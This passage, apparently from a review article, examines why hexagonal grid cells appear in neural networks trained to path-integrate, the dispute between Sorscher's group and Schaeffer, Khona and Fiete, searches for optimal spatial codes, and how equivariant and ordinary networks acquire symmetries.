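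In *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, Li, Deng and Wang (2020) experimented with a network of the same type and found hexagonal patterns only with a low learning rate and strict gradient clipping, which limits how far a single training step can move the weights. With higher learning rates, the patterns became four-sided. They also found grid-like maps in a memoryless network that located the animal from images of the room. This network does not add up movements, so if its maps are real lattices, path integration is not the only way to produce them. However, they did not report a comparison with filtered noise.

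### How a place-cell target produces hexagons

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues obtained much clearer hexagonal grids in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019) and offered a theory of why they form. They extended both the results and the theory in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (2023). Their networks had ReLU units, and their place cells had a centre-surround shape given by a difference of Gaussians, a narrow positive bump minus a wider one. Each place cell was therefore active near its centre and fell below its resting level in a ring around it.

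The theory simplifies the problem by leaving out movement. It assumes each hidden unit already has some rate map and identifies which maps allow a linear readout to reproduce the place cells with the least error.

1. The place cells determine a covariance. For any two positions, multiply each cell's activity at one by its activity at the other, and average over the cells. If all the fields have the same shape and cover a floor without edges evenly, the result depends only on the displacement between the two positions.

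2. A covariance of this kind has plane waves as its components, for the same reason that circulant matrices have waves as theirs in modular addition. The strength of each component equals the squared Fourier amplitude of a single place field at that frequency.

3. If hidden units are limited in number and their maps do not overlap, the error is smallest when they encode the strongest components. Statisticians call this principal component analysis, or PCA. For a suitable difference of Gaussians, the strongest waves all have about the same wavelength but can run in any direction. The target thus acts as a band-pass filter, which lets through a band of frequencies and suppresses the rest.

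4. Waves of the preferred wavelength can combine into stripes, squares, hexagons or less regular patterns, and all of them serve the readout equally well. The finite room tips the balance towards square lattices, because only certain waves fit into it. Non-negative activity then favours hexagons.

Whether step 3 gives a band depends on the heights of the two bumps. In the code for these networks, each bump is a softmax: a cell's Gaussian divided by the sum of all the cells' Gaussians. Each set of bumps therefore sums to 1 at every position, so the centre and surround totals cancel in the subtraction. The table gives the strength of several waves for three targets, as a percentage of the strongest. The values are for an unbounded floor, a centre width of 12 cm and, where there is a surround, a surround width of 24 cm.

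| Wave | Gaussian | Difference of Gaussians with equal heights | Difference of softmaxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Wavelength 220 cm | 89% | 55% | 10% |
| Wavelength 78 cm | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Wavelength 40 cm | 3% | 0.3% | 13% |

Only the last target's strongest component is a wave that varies with position. With a Gaussian target, the strongest component is constant, so it encodes nothing about where the animal is. With equal heights, the wide negative bump outweighs the narrow positive one, so the constant component is again the strongest.

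Adding waves that each run from −1 to 1 shows the effect of non-negativity. Three waves 120 degrees apart give a hexagonal pattern that ranges from −1.5 to 3, while two perpendicular waves give a square pattern that ranges from −2 to 2. To remove the negative values, a unit has to add a constant, which doesn't help it reproduce a target that contains no constant. Relative to the pattern's standard deviation, the constant must be at least 1.22 for the hexagon, 1.41 for a single wave and 2 for the square, so the hexagon needs the least extra activity.

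Sorscher and colleagues derive the same preference from a term that contains the cube of the activity. Averaging the cube over the floor cancels every product of three waves except those whose frequency vectors add up to zero. Three vectors of equal length add up to zero only if they point 120 degrees apart. The average cube is 1.5 for the three waves above and 0 for the two perpendicular ones.

None of these steps involves velocity. Yedidyah Dordek and colleagues had found the effect in 2016 without a recurrent network, by applying PCA with non-negative components to a fixed set of place cells with difference-of-Gaussians tuning. But their method did not reproduce a grid module. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the lattices it produces fall into two groups whose orientations differ by 30 degrees, a pattern that experimenters have not seen in animals. When a recurrent network has to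 path-integrate as well as reproduce the same targets, its lattices share one orientation. Path integration thus appears to align the lattices within a module, while the target and the non-negativity constraint produce the hexagonal pattern.

### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete asked how likely a network is to develop grid cells if it learns to path-integrate. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated room of 2.2 by 2.2 metres, using four recurrent architectures, four activation functions, three optimisers and five kinds of target. The targets were Cartesian coordinates, polar coordinates, and place cells with Gaussian, difference-of-Gaussians or difference-of-softmaxes tuning. The researchers also varied dropout, weight penalties, initial weights and the widths of the place fields.

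A network passed the navigation test if the position decoded from its output was less than 10 cm off on average. It counted as having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above a threshold, such as 0.8. Nearly 90% of the networks learned the task, but only about 10% of those had any grid-like unit, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022).

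The breakdown by target is more informative than the overall percentage. Networks trained on Cartesian, polar or Gaussian targets navigated well without grid cells. Grid cells required a difference of softmaxes as the target, or a difference of Gaussians very close to it. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the earlier papers described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, whereas the published code used softmaxes. When they trained networks on the target as described, no grid cells formed, consistent with the table above.

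The theory was less accurate inside the range where it predicts grids. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the heights of the two Gaussians within that range, and most networks scored no better than filtered noise. In a denser search of 1,086 runs, one run exceeded the scores from the difference of softmaxes, but two others with the same settings and different random seeds did not. A band in the target's spectrum therefore seems necessary for grids in these networks but is not sufficient.

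Even the successful networks lacked some properties of real grid cells. Almost all of them had a single module, and its spacing grew with the width of the place fields. The theory also explains this, because when the surround is twice as wide as the centre, the preferred wavelength is about 6.5 times the centre width. The modeller's choice of width therefore sets the spacing. Schaeffer and colleagues then made the place cells more realistic by giving most of them several fields and varying the field widths from 6 cm to 1 metre. The networks navigated as accurately as before but no longer developed grid cells.

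From these results, they argued that the earlier models contained grid cells because the modellers had chosen targets that produce them. They added that nobody would have predicted grid cells from path integration in this way without already knowing that they exist. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist who was not involved, made a similar point in the McGovern Institute's article, saying that because networks have many adjustable parameters, reproducing a known result is less surprising than predicting a new one.

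### The reply and the rejoinders

Sorscher and several co-authors replied in November 2022 with *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. According to *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), Sorscher's group argued that the unified theory already accounted for the failures in the sweep. They also disputed two of the findings, saying that networks trained on the difference of softmaxes were robust to the width of the place fields, and that Gaussian targets could also produce lattices with suitable settings. They provided new code with the second claim.

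The theory can still predict lattices from Gaussian targets, because it assumes that the hidden units' maps are orthogonal, so no two units may carry the same component. Only one unit can use the constant, and the others have to use waves of higher frequency. Schaeffer and colleagues object that this would give thousands of units hundreds of different spacings, while rodents have an estimated four to eight modules. They also point out that the maps of real grid cells are far from orthogonal, because many cells in each module have nearly identical maps.

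Schaeffer and colleagues then examined the new code. It produced square lattices, not hexagonal ones, and its architecture resembled Banino's network more than the recurrent networks of the earlier papers. The lattices appeared in a layer with 50% dropout but not in the recurrent units. Reducing the dropout, lowering the learning rate or changing the optimiser made the lattices disappear without making navigation worse. The group also tested the simpler recurrent networks with Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 cm in steps of 2.5 cm, using both ReLU and tanh. The grid scores were mostly below those of filtered noise.

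The dispute over width is harder to judge. According to Schaeffer's summary of the original result, changing the width from 12 cm to 11 or 13 cm eliminates the grids. The reply reported grids throughout that range, in networks with 4,096 hidden units instead of 1,024. Schaeffer and colleagues reran their 8 to 20 cm sweep with 4,096 units and again found the grids very sensitive to the width. Zhang and colleagues later used a centre width of 20 cm, also with 4,096 units, and obtained regular hexagonal grids after adding a leak, which carries over part of each unit's activity from one time step to the next. This suggests that the range of workable widths depends on other settings, so neither "robust" nor "fragile" describes the grids well.

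The rejoinder also tested the theory's explanation of hexagons, which implies that replacing tanh with ReLU should favour hexagonal lattices over square ones. Across three random seeds for each activation function, the hexagonal scores rose, but the square scores rose more, and the same networks contained both kinds of lattice. The cubic term is also present for most activation functions that treat positive and negative inputs differently, including a slightly shifted tanh that still allows negative activity, so it is not specific to non-negativity.

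Recordings of place cells also cast doubt on two of the theory's assumptions. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, found it unlikely that the place cell population covers space evenly or that individual cells have centre-surround tuning.

The networks' fit to brain data has not settled the matter. In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues, including Sorscher, reported that such networks predicted activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that this fit reflects the number of dimensions in the networks' activity. A linear regression can fit more patterns when it has more independent patterns to combine, whatever their origin. Across combinations of architecture and activation function, networks with higher-dimensional activity predicted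 the recordings better, but Schaeffer and colleagues call this correlation preliminary evidence.

Much of the disagreement is about emphasis. Both sides accept that a network can path-integrate without hexagonal grids, and that the activation function and the frequencies in the target affect whether grids form. Sorscher and colleagues said so in their theory from the start. But a 2020 version of their paper said that grids arise "generically" in biologically plausible networks trained to path-integrate, whereas the published abstract refers to simple, biologically plausible constraints. *NeuroAI*, a commentary on the published paper by Frey, Mathis and Mathis (2023), also treats it as a theory of the constraints under which grids form.

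The sides still disagree about how special the successful settings are, whether Gaussian targets are among them and, most importantly, whether a centre-surround target is plausible. Dorrell and Whittington find the fine-tuning argument interesting but not fatal, because a brain could simply have the right parameters. They think a more serious problem is that Gaussian curves fit place cells better than differences of Gaussians do. If the brain lacks a target with the right band of frequencies, this mechanism cannot explain its grid cells, however reliably it works in a network.

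### Other learning rules and other constraints

The networks in this dispute learned by backpropagation through time, which sends errors backwards through every earlier time step and is unlikely to occur in a brain. Tang, Barron and Bogacz (2024), in *Learning Grid Cells by Predictive Coding*, replaced it with a rule that uses only local information. At each time step, the network adjusts its hidden activity to reduce two errors: how far its output is from the place cell activity, and how far its hidden activity is from what it predicted from the previous step. Each connection then changes according to the activity and error of the neurons it joins.

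A network with 2,048 hidden units and a difference-of-softmaxes target developed hexagonal grids much like those of a standard recurrent network. The grids persisted when the room size or the number of hidden units changed. With a Gaussian target, the network navigated just as well but had no hexagonal units, and with tanh in the recurrent layer its maps became shapeless. The learning rule therefore mattered less than the target and the activation function.

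Tang and colleagues also removed the velocity input. The network could no longer path-integrate, and its errors were larger than those of a model that always guesses the starting position, but its grid scores stayed about the same. Together with the Gaussian result, this shows that grids are neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to navigate.

An even simpler version had no time steps. It only learned to reconstruct the place-cell activity at 900 positions from 256 hidden units, and hexagonal maps still appeared. Removing either the non-negativity constraint or the penalty that kept most units silent made the maps disappear. Tang and colleagues suggest that this penalty has a similar effect to orthogonality in PCA, since units that are rarely active overlap less.

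Networks can also develop grids without a centre-surround target. *Conformal Isometry of Lie Group Representation in Recurrent Network of Grid Cells* (2022) describes a recurrent network whose objective also rewards conformal isometry, which means that equal small steps should change the activity by equal amounts. This condition is much like Gao and colleagues' isotropic scaling. The network developed hexagonal grids and path-integrated almost exactly for 30 steps. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the same work for its finding that networks trained with Gaussian targets but without the additional term had no lattices. Dorrell and Whittington argue that terms of this kind also favour a band of frequencies. A code that varies too slowly does not distinguish nearby positions, and one that varies too fast makes them too different. If so, networks trained with this term and those trained with centre-surround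 targets develop hexagons in much the same way, despite their different objectives.

### Path integration without the grid units

The experiments so far compare whole networks. Ablation, or silencing some of the units in a trained network, can show whether grid units help with navigation in the networks that have them. Dorrell and Whittington review two such studies, by Vemund Schøyen and colleagues (2023) and by Markus Pettersen and colleagues. The networks in these studies could keep track of position without their grid cells. Both studies found that the networks also contain band-like cells, which fire in parallel stripes across the room and seem to perform path integration.

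Chu and colleagues (2025) explained how this works, again according to Dorrell and Whittington. The network splits movement on the floor into movement along two directions. For each direction, a group of units forms a ring attractor, a circuit in which a bump of activity moves around a ring as the animal moves along that direction. Each position on the ring represents a phase of a wave. Because the units respond to movement along only one direction, their rate maps consist of stripes.

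The network can then compute the activity of hexagonal units from the two rings. A hexagonal lattice needs three waves, but their frequency vectors add up to zero, so the first two phases determine the third. If the first two are 100 and 150 degrees, for example, the third is −250 degrees, or 110 degrees. The network therefore only has to update two phases and combine them. It combines them because the objective rewards it, even though the two rings already suffice for navigation.

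The ablations show that these networks can navigate without single units that combine harmonics into a hexagonal pattern. They do not show that the networks can navigate without harmonics, because a band cell is itself a harmonic, a single plane wave. In the leading circuit models of the brain, by contrast, grid cells help update position.

### What a search without grids can rule out

The sweeps produced thousands of networks that path-integrate accurately without grid cells, and even one would show that learning path integration does not necessarily produce them. This conclusion does not depend on how the researchers chose their settings or on whether the networks resemble a brain.

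It is much harder to show that a given target never leads to grids. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grids before, and tested only some of the possible combinations, so their figure of about 10% describes only that selection. The percentage would have been lower if they had included more Gaussian targets, and higher with more differences of softmaxes. The square lattices in the reply's code came from an unusual combination of dropout, learning rate and optimiser, which shows that even a large sweep can narrowly miss a result.

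The Cartesian target is another example. Cueva and Wei reported lattices with it, while Schaeffer and colleagues found none. But the options they list for their sweep do not include the activity penalty, the noise inside each unit or the optimiser that Cueva and Wei used, so both studies may be right about their own networks. The earlier lattices also might not have passed a comparison with filtered noise, because they had few periods.

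The grid score also limits the conclusions. A band cell gets a low grid score because its stripes do not line up with themselves after a 60-degree rotation, so a network that tracks position entirely with plane waves could be classed as a network without grids. With Cartesian targets, a network in a closed room may not need waves at all, since it could use activity that simply rises with x and y. Distinguishing these solutions would require examining the frequencies across the network's whole population, which the grid score of its best unit does not reveal.

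After their failures, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed dropping the place-cell target and instead specifying what a good code for position should do, such as distinguish very many positions and tolerate errors. Dorrell and Whittington report that a later network from the same group followed this approach. It had to path-integrate with non-negative activity of fixed total size, keep the codes for different positions apart, and preserve short distances. It developed several modules of aligned hexagonal grids without a place-cell target.

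## Searches for the optimal code: when hexagonal grids win

Researchers can search directly for the best code instead of training a network. They adjust the activity of each neuron at each position, and can drop one requirement at a time to see whether hexagonal grids still appear. In their January 2026 review, Dorrell and Whittington compared the optimal codes under two measures of coding quality, with and without path integration, and with few or many neurons.

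### Two measures of coding quality

Both measures compare pairs of positions, x and x′, with the activity patterns g(x) and g(x′) that encode them. The linear measure comes from work by Anirvan Sengupta and colleagues (2018) on similarity matching, in which similar inputs should have similar patterns. It is the average over all pairs of

(x·x′ − α) · (g(x)·g(x′)),

and the best code makes this average as large as possible. The product x·x′ is high for nearby positions, such as neighbouring points on a circle, and α is a threshold. Overlapping patterns raise the score for pairs above the threshold and lower it for pairs below.

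The nonlinear measure, introduced by Dorrell and colleagues, is the average of

χ(x, x′) · exp(−‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² / 2σ²), where χ(x, x′) = 1 − exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2l²),

and the best code makes it as small as possible. The exponential describes how easily a decoder could confuse the two patterns, and σ is roughly the distance at which patterns become distinguishable. The factor χ discounts positions much less than l apart, which the animal doesn't need to tell apart.

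In the comparison, activity cannot be negative and each pattern has length 1, so the squared distance between two patterns lies between 0 and 2. Suppose 2σ² is 0.2. Moving two similar patterns from a squared distance of 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the exponential by 0.23, while moving two very different patterns from 1.6 to 1.8 lowers it by only 0.0002. Both changes count equally in the linear measure if the positions are equally far apart. A code can therefore score well on the linear measure by separating patterns that were already distinct while leaving others easy to confuse.

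### Which code wins

Path integration enters the comparison as the linear update rule, with one matrix for each movement. Dorrell and Whittington found these optimal codes:

| Neurons | Measure | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than positions | Linear | Place cells | One grid module |
| Fewer than positions | Nonlinear | Cells with several irregular fields | Several grid modules |
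| More than positions | Either | Place cells | Place cells |

Sengupta and colleagues had already proved a version of the result in the last row, for the linear measure on circles and spheres with infinitely many neurons. Path integration makes no difference there because the linear rule excludes almost nothing when there are as many neurons as positions.

Place cells and grid cells are closely related. Dorrell and colleagues describe place cells on a closed ring as the lattice with the lowest possible frequency, with one field per lap. A theory of grid cells therefore needs to explain why their fields repeat before the animal has covered all the space.

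### Why a module consists of shifted copies

A ring-shaped corridor 10 metres long illustrates the reason. Suppose the code needs detail down to a wavelength of 0.5 metres. A place field this sharp contains all 20 frequencies that fit into the corridor down to that wavelength. Under the linear rule, each frequency takes up two dimensions and the constant one, so the code needs 41 neurons. If the fields repeat every metre, only the wavelengths of 1 and 0.5 metres remain, and five neurons are enough.

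But positions exactly a metre apart now have the same pattern. Adding five neurons whose fields repeat every 1.43 metres, or seven times per lap, distinguishes these positions. The joint pattern of the two groups repeats only after 10 metres, so ten neurons can cover the whole corridor. They tolerate less noise, however, because positions 3 metres apart produce the same pattern in the first group and differ by only a tenth of a cycle in the second.

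Reading such a code requires a nonlinear decoder. The animal is at a given position only if both groups match it, but a linear decoder adds their evidence, so it also responds at positions that only one group matches. According to Dorrell and Whittington, this is why linear measures do not benefit from several modules.

The need to save neurons does not explain why all five neurons in a group share a period. For coding alone, sharing a period is a flaw, because positions one period apart produce the same responses in all five neurons. Using different periods, or differently rotated lattices on a floor, would usually distinguish more positions. The search does produce irregular fields when it uses the nonlinear measure without path integration.

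Shared periods make the code easier to update when the animal moves. If the neurons in a group are shifted copies of one another, the active neuron and the step together determine which neuron should be active next, regardless of which of the active neuron's fields the animal is in. Each group can also update separately. In the corridor, a half-metre step advances one group by 0.5 of a cycle and the other by 0.35. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Representations for Space Generates Multi-Modular Grid Cells*, compare this to arithmetic without carrying, since no group's update depends on another's.

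The linear rule leads to the same arrangement by limiting the number of frequencies. Shifted copies contain the same waves with different phases, so adding another copy uses no new frequencies. A neuron with its own period would usually add several.

### Why hexagons, and why several modules

Dorrell and colleagues explain the remaining features of the code by adding requirements one at a time. The first is non-negative activity, which again favours patterns that need only a small added constant. Adding the harmonic 0.35·cos 2θ to the wave cos θ reduces that constant from 1.41 to 0.94 times the pattern's standard deviation. Combining a wave with its harmonics therefore lets neurons use their limited activity better, and it produces regularly repeating peaks.

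Non-negativity alone does not determine the spacing or shape of the lattice. Waves much longer than the area the animal visits barely change within it, while waves much shorter than l mainly separate positions that do not need separating. The useful frequencies therefore lie in a band. The waves that make up a cell's lattice firing pattern also form a lattice on a map of frequencies, and a hexagonal lattice fits the most points into the band. The corresponding firing pattern is also hexagonal.

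The harmonics that help a single neuron are a poor choice for the population. Waves with periods of 60 and 30 centimetres both repeat after 60 centimetres, but waves with periods of 60 and 43 centimetres do not both repeat until 25.8 metres. The nonlinear measure therefore penalises simple ratios between frequencies. Modules are a compromise, with harmonics inside each module and no simple ratios between modules. In the simulations, a code with few neurons had one module, and adding neurons or reducing σ produced more modules.

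Dorrell and colleagues also removed each requirement in turn in simulations on a small torus. Without non-negativity, the neurons had irregular wavy patterns. Without the separation objective, they had random mixtures of waves on top of a large constant. Without the linear rule, they had irregularly scattered bumps. All three were necessary for grids in this model. But the argument that grids are optimal is heuristic and relies on numerical searches, which could miss a better code because the problem is not convex.

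### Codes that preserve distances

Another family of objectives builds on conformal isometry, which for small steps requires

‖g(x + Δx) − g(x)‖ = s‖Δx‖.

The scale s is the same in every direction and, in the stricter version, at every position. A downstream circuit could then read short distances on the floor from distances between activity patterns.

In 2024, Markus Pettersen and colleagues optimised such a code without path integration. As Dorrell and Whittington describe it, the main term of their objective is the average of

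exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2σ²) · (‖x − x′‖ − ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖)²,

where σ is now a distance on the floor. The first factor limits the comparison to nearby positions, and the second measures how badly the code distorts their distance.

Like the conformal isometry terms in recurrent networks, this objective favours a band of frequencies. Very short waves do badly because their patterns repeat after one wavelength, so some nearby positions get patterns that are too similar. Dorrell and Whittington calculated the loss for single-frequency codes and found that the best frequencies lie on a ring with radius proportional to 1/σ. When σ was much larger than the environment, place cells were optimal again.

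The codes that Pettersen and colleagues found had hexagonal fields with a single spacing, but the lattices fell into two groups rotated about 30 degrees from each other, as in codes fitted to difference-of-Gaussians place cells. Adding path integration aligned the two groups in both cases. The hexagons also depend on an additional term that the researchers applied to the summed activity. An equivalent term for squared activity did not produce hexagons, and Dorrell and Whittington do not know why.

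Ruiqi Gao, Dehong Xu and colleagues combined distance preservation with path integration in a series of models that began with *Learning Grid Cells as Vector Representation of Self-Position Coupled with Matrix Representation* (2018). *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) built distance preservation into the network instead of rewarding it. For each direction, the network divides the step length by the size of the change that a unit step would cause, so that equal steps change the activity equally. The networks learned hexagonal patterns with ordinary Gaussian place cells as the target. Without the normalisation, they learned stripes or other non-hexagonal patterns.

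Some of these networks used tanh, which allows negative activity, so hexagons can form without non-negative activity. However, the weights from grid units to place cells could not be negative. Dorrell and colleagues say they are unsure how to reconcile their finding that non-negativity is vital with an earlier model by Gao's group, which produced grids even without this restriction on the weights.

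Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for hexagons. They reason that a module's activity forms a torus, that conformal isometry makes the lattice's two shortest repeat vectors equally long, and that the lattice must therefore be square or hexagonal. The last step does not follow, because two equally long vectors 75 degrees apart generate a lattice that is neither. They then argue that a hexagonal lattice fits more useful frequencies below a cut-off than a square one, which is the same packing argument that Dorrell and colleagues use. The experiments therefore support a link between distance preservation and hexagons better than this derivation does.

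These models contain several modules only because the researchers divided the neurons into blocks in advance. According to Dorrell and Whittington, only the model by Dorrell and colleagues and the self-supervised network by Schaeffer and colleagues produce several modules of shifted lattices as the optimal solution.

### Several modules in a self-supervised network

Schaeffer and colleagues trained a recurrent network that had no output and no information about its absolute position. Each training batch contained the same steps in many different orders, so the simulated paths often crossed and all ended at the same point. A small auxiliary network converted each velocity into a matrix of recurrent weights, and the activity was non-negative with length 1. The objective had four parts:

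- A separation loss penalises similar patterns at positions more than a set distance apart, using the same exponential as Dorrell and colleagues.
- A path-invariance loss penalises different patterns at the same position when the network reaches it by different routes.
- A capacity loss pulls all patterns towards one another, so that the training area takes up little of the available activity space and leaves room for other places.
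- A conformal isometry loss penalises variation in how much the activity changes per unit of distance.

By comparison, Dorrell and colleagues needed only the separation objective, with path integration, non-negativity and limited activity as constraints.

Schaeffer and colleagues' network developed three modules, and several modules appeared across the range of settings they tested. They varied the main settings by about half an order of magnitude and lacked the computing power for a wider search. The network was trained on paths that stayed within about 1.2 metres of the start, but its grids kept their spacing in simulated boxes up to 4 metres wide.

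Removing the capacity loss from Schaeffer's network left a single module, even though the nonlinear separation loss remained. A nonlinear measure is therefore not enough to produce several modules, at least in this network. Reducing the scale σ adds modules in the analysis by Dorrell and colleagues, but in Schaeffer's network it makes the cells resemble place cells. Similar results from the two models therefore do not yet mean that the same mechanism controls the number of modules in both.

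### How much comes from the task

Dorrell and Whittington conclude that grid cells are the most efficient path-integrating code for space, given biological limits. Two of the conditions behind this result come from the task, in which movements combine in the same way everywhere and the animal has to distinguish positions over some range with some precision.

Only the requirement of non-negative activity can favour a code with hexagonal cells over rotated versions of the same code. Both measures in the comparison depend only on dot products and distances between patterns. Rotating all patterns together in activity space changes the tuning of every neuron but leaves these quantities unchanged. It also keeps every pattern at length 1, and the linear rule still holds with correspondingly rotated matrices. Path integration and coding quality are therefore equally good in every rotated version.

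The path-integration requirement in this comparison also restricts the learner, because one matrix has to make each update. A nonlinear circuit could also path-integrate with the irregular multi-field code, so the comparison shows only that grids are the best among codes that satisfy the linear rule.

Whether neurons are scarce depends on how much space the code has to cover. At a resolution of 10 centimetres, a box 2 metres wide contains 400 positions and a field 100 metres wide contains a million. Dorrell and Whittington put the number of grid cells in a rat in the tens of thousands, which is more than enough for the positions in the box but too few for those in the field. The case for grids is much stronger if evolution optimised the code for large ranges rather than for the enclosures where researchers usually record it.

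### Objectives chosen with grids in mind

Everyone who designed these objectives knew what grid cells look like. Schaeffer and colleagues openly list coding properties that theorists had already found in the grid code, such as high capacity and well-separated patterns, and describe their challenge as finding which are sufficient for grid cells to emerge. Their network has no hand-designed place-cell target, but they still chose its losses by working backwards from the grid code.

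The nonlinear measure has a similar history, since Dorrell and Whittington say that the failings of linear measures motivated it. It can also be justified without reference to grids, because separating patterns further brings little benefit once a noisy decoder can distinguish them. The capacity loss is harder to justify independently. Schaeffer and colleagues find it puzzling that this loss concentrates the patterns, when standard arguments from information theory favour spreading them out.

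A peer reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's article made the general point that if researchers adjust a model until grids appear, and also treat the grids as evidence for the function they assumed, they cannot draw strong conclusions about either. Another reviewer suggested that several modules might need a different theory rather than an extra constraint on the existing one.

Dorrell and Whittington reply that a theory includes its parameters, and that researchers should judge the whole by its predictions. They think their account of modules is the most parsimonious available, but accept that it could be wrong. They also concede that they overstated the experimental evidence linking grid cells to path integration, although they still think it suggests a link.

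Their main defence in the review is that researchers have formalised accuracy, path integration and biological limits in many different ways and still obtained grids. For example, Rebecca R. G. and colleagues required that the animal's movement be decodable from successive patterns of neural activity, instead of using movement to update the activity, and derived a single hexagonal module. This variety makes it less likely that grids depend on one arbitrary formula.

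The agreement between the models is weaker evidence for the ingredients they share. Dorrell and Whittington note that non-negative activity or weights recur throughout this work. The two models with several modules also share a nonlinear separation measure and a matrix for each movement, so they do not independently confirm these choices.

Predictions about features that were not used to choose the objective are a better test of the theory. Dorrell and colleagues calculated that the lattices of two modules should differ in orientation by 3 to 8 degrees, so that they do not confuse the same positions. A preliminary comparison with recordings published in 2012 supported this prediction. The theory also predicts regular lattices in three dimensions, but recordings have not shown them.

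## Built-in versus learned symmetry: equivariant networks compared with ordinary ones

In the searches for grids, the researchers required the codes to follow a linear update rule. Engineers who know a symmetry of a problem impose a similar constraint by restricting a network's layers so that its output always transforms along with its input. Such an equivariant network has harmonic structure before any training, so finding that structure in it gives no information about the task. Ordinary networks are more informative because they can fail to acquire the symmetry.

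### From equivariance to convolution

On C₅, a linear layer multiplies a list of five inputs by a 5 × 5 matrix W, where W(i, j) is the weight from input j to output i. Suppose that shifting the input by one place must shift the output by one place.

1. After the shift, input j sits at place j + 1, and its effect on output i must reappear at output i + 1. This requires W(i + 1, j + 1) = W(i, j), counting places modulo 5.
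2. Each weight therefore depends only on the difference i − j. The matrix is circulant, and five numbers w(0), …, w(4) replace 25 separate weights.
3. The output is y(i) = w(i)x(0) + w(i − 1)x(1) + … + w(i − 4)x(4). This is a convolution, which applies the same filter w at every place.
4. If the input is the wave e^(2πikj/5), the output is the same wave multiplied by ŵ(k). Every input is a sum of such waves, so ŷ(k) = ŵ(k)x̂(k) for each k.

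In other words, the matrix is diagonal in the Fourier basis. For example, the filter (2, 1, 0, 0, 1) multiplies the constant component by 4, frequency 1 by 2.62 and frequency 2 by 0.38. The derivation doesn't depend on a task or training, and it works equally well for a filter of random numbers.

Diagonal layers do not make the neurons wave-shaped. With the same filter, the one-hot code for 3 produces the bump (0, 0, 1, 2, 1). The activation function also mixes frequencies. A cosine of frequency 1 has the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, and ReLU turns them into 1, 0.31, 0, 0 and 0.31. The result contains a constant and frequencies 1 and 2. The network remains equivariant because ReLU treats every position the same way.

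Rotations in space are harder to build into a network because common operations such as ReLU can break the symmetry. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, give the example of the vector (1, 1). A half turn makes it (−1, −1), which ReLU replaces with (0, 0), whereas applying ReLU first and then turning gives (−1, −1). They describe three ways to avoid such problems: storing a value for every element of the group, building the features from irreps (for rotations, from spherical harmonics), or turning each input to a standard orientation first. Only the irrep method stores harmonics explicitly.

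### Measuring learned symmetry

To find out how closely an ordinary network f respects a transformation g, researchers compare two routes: transforming the input before applying the network, and applying the network before transforming the output. McConkey, Balla and colleagues (2026), in *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks*, define the equivariance error as

|f(g·x) − g·f(x)|

and average its size over inputs and transformations. The calculation does not need the correct answers. A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly invariant, so the error is only meaningful alongside the network's accuracy.

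*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* applies the same idea to very small transformations. The 2022 study evaluated 410 image classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers. Larger models, more data and better training methods reduced the equivariance error more than an architectural change designed to reduce it. The classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and the gap widened for images unlike the training data.

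### Which symmetries transformers learn

The usual way to teach an ordinary network a symmetry is data augmentation, which means training it on transformed copies of each example. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested which symmetries a small transformer learns from a limited number of copies. The transformer had two blocks, each with one attention head, and about 51,000 parameters. It was trained to classify objects from point clouds, which are sets of points on an object's surface.

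One of their data sets has five classes: a sphere, a torus, a double torus, two separate spheres and two linked tori. A torus remains a torus if one moves, rotates or enlarges it, stretches it along one axis, or shears it (slants it to one side), so the correct labels are invariant to all these transformations. But stretching and shearing change an object's angles, while moving, rotating, reflecting and uniformly enlarging it do not.

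For each symmetry group, the researchers measured accuracy on transformed test objects and invariance error, which is how much the predicted class probabilities differed between an object and its transformed copies. A few copies of each training example were enough for high accuracy and low invariance error on the angle-preserving groups. Groups that included stretches and shears needed many more copies, and accuracy was still lower and invariance error higher.

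Results on ModelNet10, a collection of everyday objects in ten categories, showed more levels of difficulty. The transformer learned translation and scaling most easily and needed more copies for rotations and reflections. It had more trouble with combinations, such as rotating and moving an object at the same time.

The five-class experiment is direct evidence of a learner's bias. The labels have both kinds of symmetry, but the transformer learns one kind much more easily, which task symmetry alone cannot explain.

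Group size might explain some of the difficulty. A rotation in space has three free parameters and a general invertible matrix has nine, so the same number of copies covers the larger group more thinly. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest this as one reason why combinations are hard. However, on the five-class data, the transformer efficiently learned combinations of rotation, translation and scaling, which have seven parameters, but struggled with volume-preserving linear transformations, which have eight. One extra parameter seems unlikely to make so much difference, although the two groups also distort objects by different amounts.

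Comparing architectures avoids this problem because the group and the data stay the same. On ModelNet10, the researchers compared the transformer with two other networks of almost the same size. DeepSets processes each point separately and adds up the results. PointNet also processes points separately, but its subnetworks predict a matrix from the whole cloud and apply it to every point, which can turn an object to a standard orientation. None of the three networks depends on the order of the points.

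Training used small transformations, and the harder test used larger ones that the networks had not seen:

| Transformation | Training range | Harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation and reflection | 0 to 90 degrees | 90 to 180 degrees |
| Translation | 0 to 1.5 units | 1.5 to 3 units |
| Scaling | 1 to 1.5 times | 1.5 to 2 times |

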